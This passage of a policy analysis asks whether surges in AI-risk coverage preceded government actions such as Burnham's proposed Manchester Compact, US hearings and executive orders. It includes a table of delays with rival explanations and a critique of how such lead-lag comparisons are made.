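Two weeks after the post, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that the British prime minister wanted to broker an international AI agreement while Britain led the G20 group of major economies in 2027. On November 30, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The planned agreement, known as the Manchester Compact, would call for outside safety checks, disclosure of incidents and a way for people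 to step in (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

Burnham had other reasons to act. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he cited evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. Britain's AI Security Institute had also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods, and Britain would have led the G20 in 2027 regardless of what Coxon wrote. The surge could plausibly have had some influence, because the September report shows that Burnham was already seeking an agreement while the story was in the news. But the November proposal could easily have followed from the attack and the institute's warning.

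As of December 5, 2026, the surge in coverage does not appear to have led to any national law restricting advanced AI. Three months is a short time for legislation, so the lack of a law is not yet good evidence that the coverage failed to influence lawmakers.

### The episodes compared

The table gives the delay from the most closely related warning to each action. It does not imply that the warning caused the action.

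| Coverage | Government action | Delay | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking's BBC interview, December 2014 | White House report sets superintelligence aside, October 2016 | 22 months | Rapid progress in machine learning |
| Pause letter, March 22, 2023 | First Senate "Oversight of AI" hearing, May 16 | 55 days | ChatGPT's release |
| Extinction statement, May 30, 2023 | Britain announces summit, June 7 | 8 days | Existing taskforce; meeting with company heads |
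| Extinction statement | Von der Leyen quotes it, September 13 | 106 days | AI Act already in progress |
| Extinction statement | US executive order, October 30 | 153 days | Earlier White House work on AI |
| Debate over SB 1047, 2024 | Newsom vetoes the bill, September 29 | Not applicable | Company opposition; objections to the bill's scope |
| No known surge | Trump revokes the executive order, January 20, 2025 | Not applicable | Change of president |
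| No known surge | Newsom signs SB 53, September 29, 2025 | Not applicable | Expert report; narrower bill |
| Coxon post, September 8, 2026 | Cruz and other members of Congress respond | 1 to 3 days | Summer security incidents; earlier warnings |
| Coxon post | Trump says he has no extinction concerns, September 10 | 2 days | Existing support for fast AI development |
| Coxon post | Sanders and Casar introduce a ban, September | About 3 weeks or less | Security incidents; Casar's earlier campaign |
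| Coxon post | Burnham sets out Manchester Compact plans, November 30 | 83 days | Cyberattack; scheduled G20 presidency |

The length of these delays depends on the event they are counted from. Britain announced its summit 8 days after the extinction statement, 77 days after the pause letter and 189 days after ChatGPT's release. The first figure could be used to argue that warnings work quickly, and the last to argue that the technology itself drove events.

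Some effects also take far longer to appear than most lead-lag tests allow. Lord Fairfax quoted the extinction statement in the House of Lords in January 2026, 31 months after its publication. A test that looked back only two weeks, as Schiff's did, would miss this effect. A 31-month test would cover so many other events that nobody could separate their effects.

The table also contains mostly episodes that people remember because a government did something. A fairer comparison would identify every surge in coverage by a fixed rule, record government actions over the following six months, and do the same for quiet periods. If governments took new action after eight of ten surges and in seven of ten quiet periods, coverage would have made little difference, even though a law, summit or speech followed most surges.
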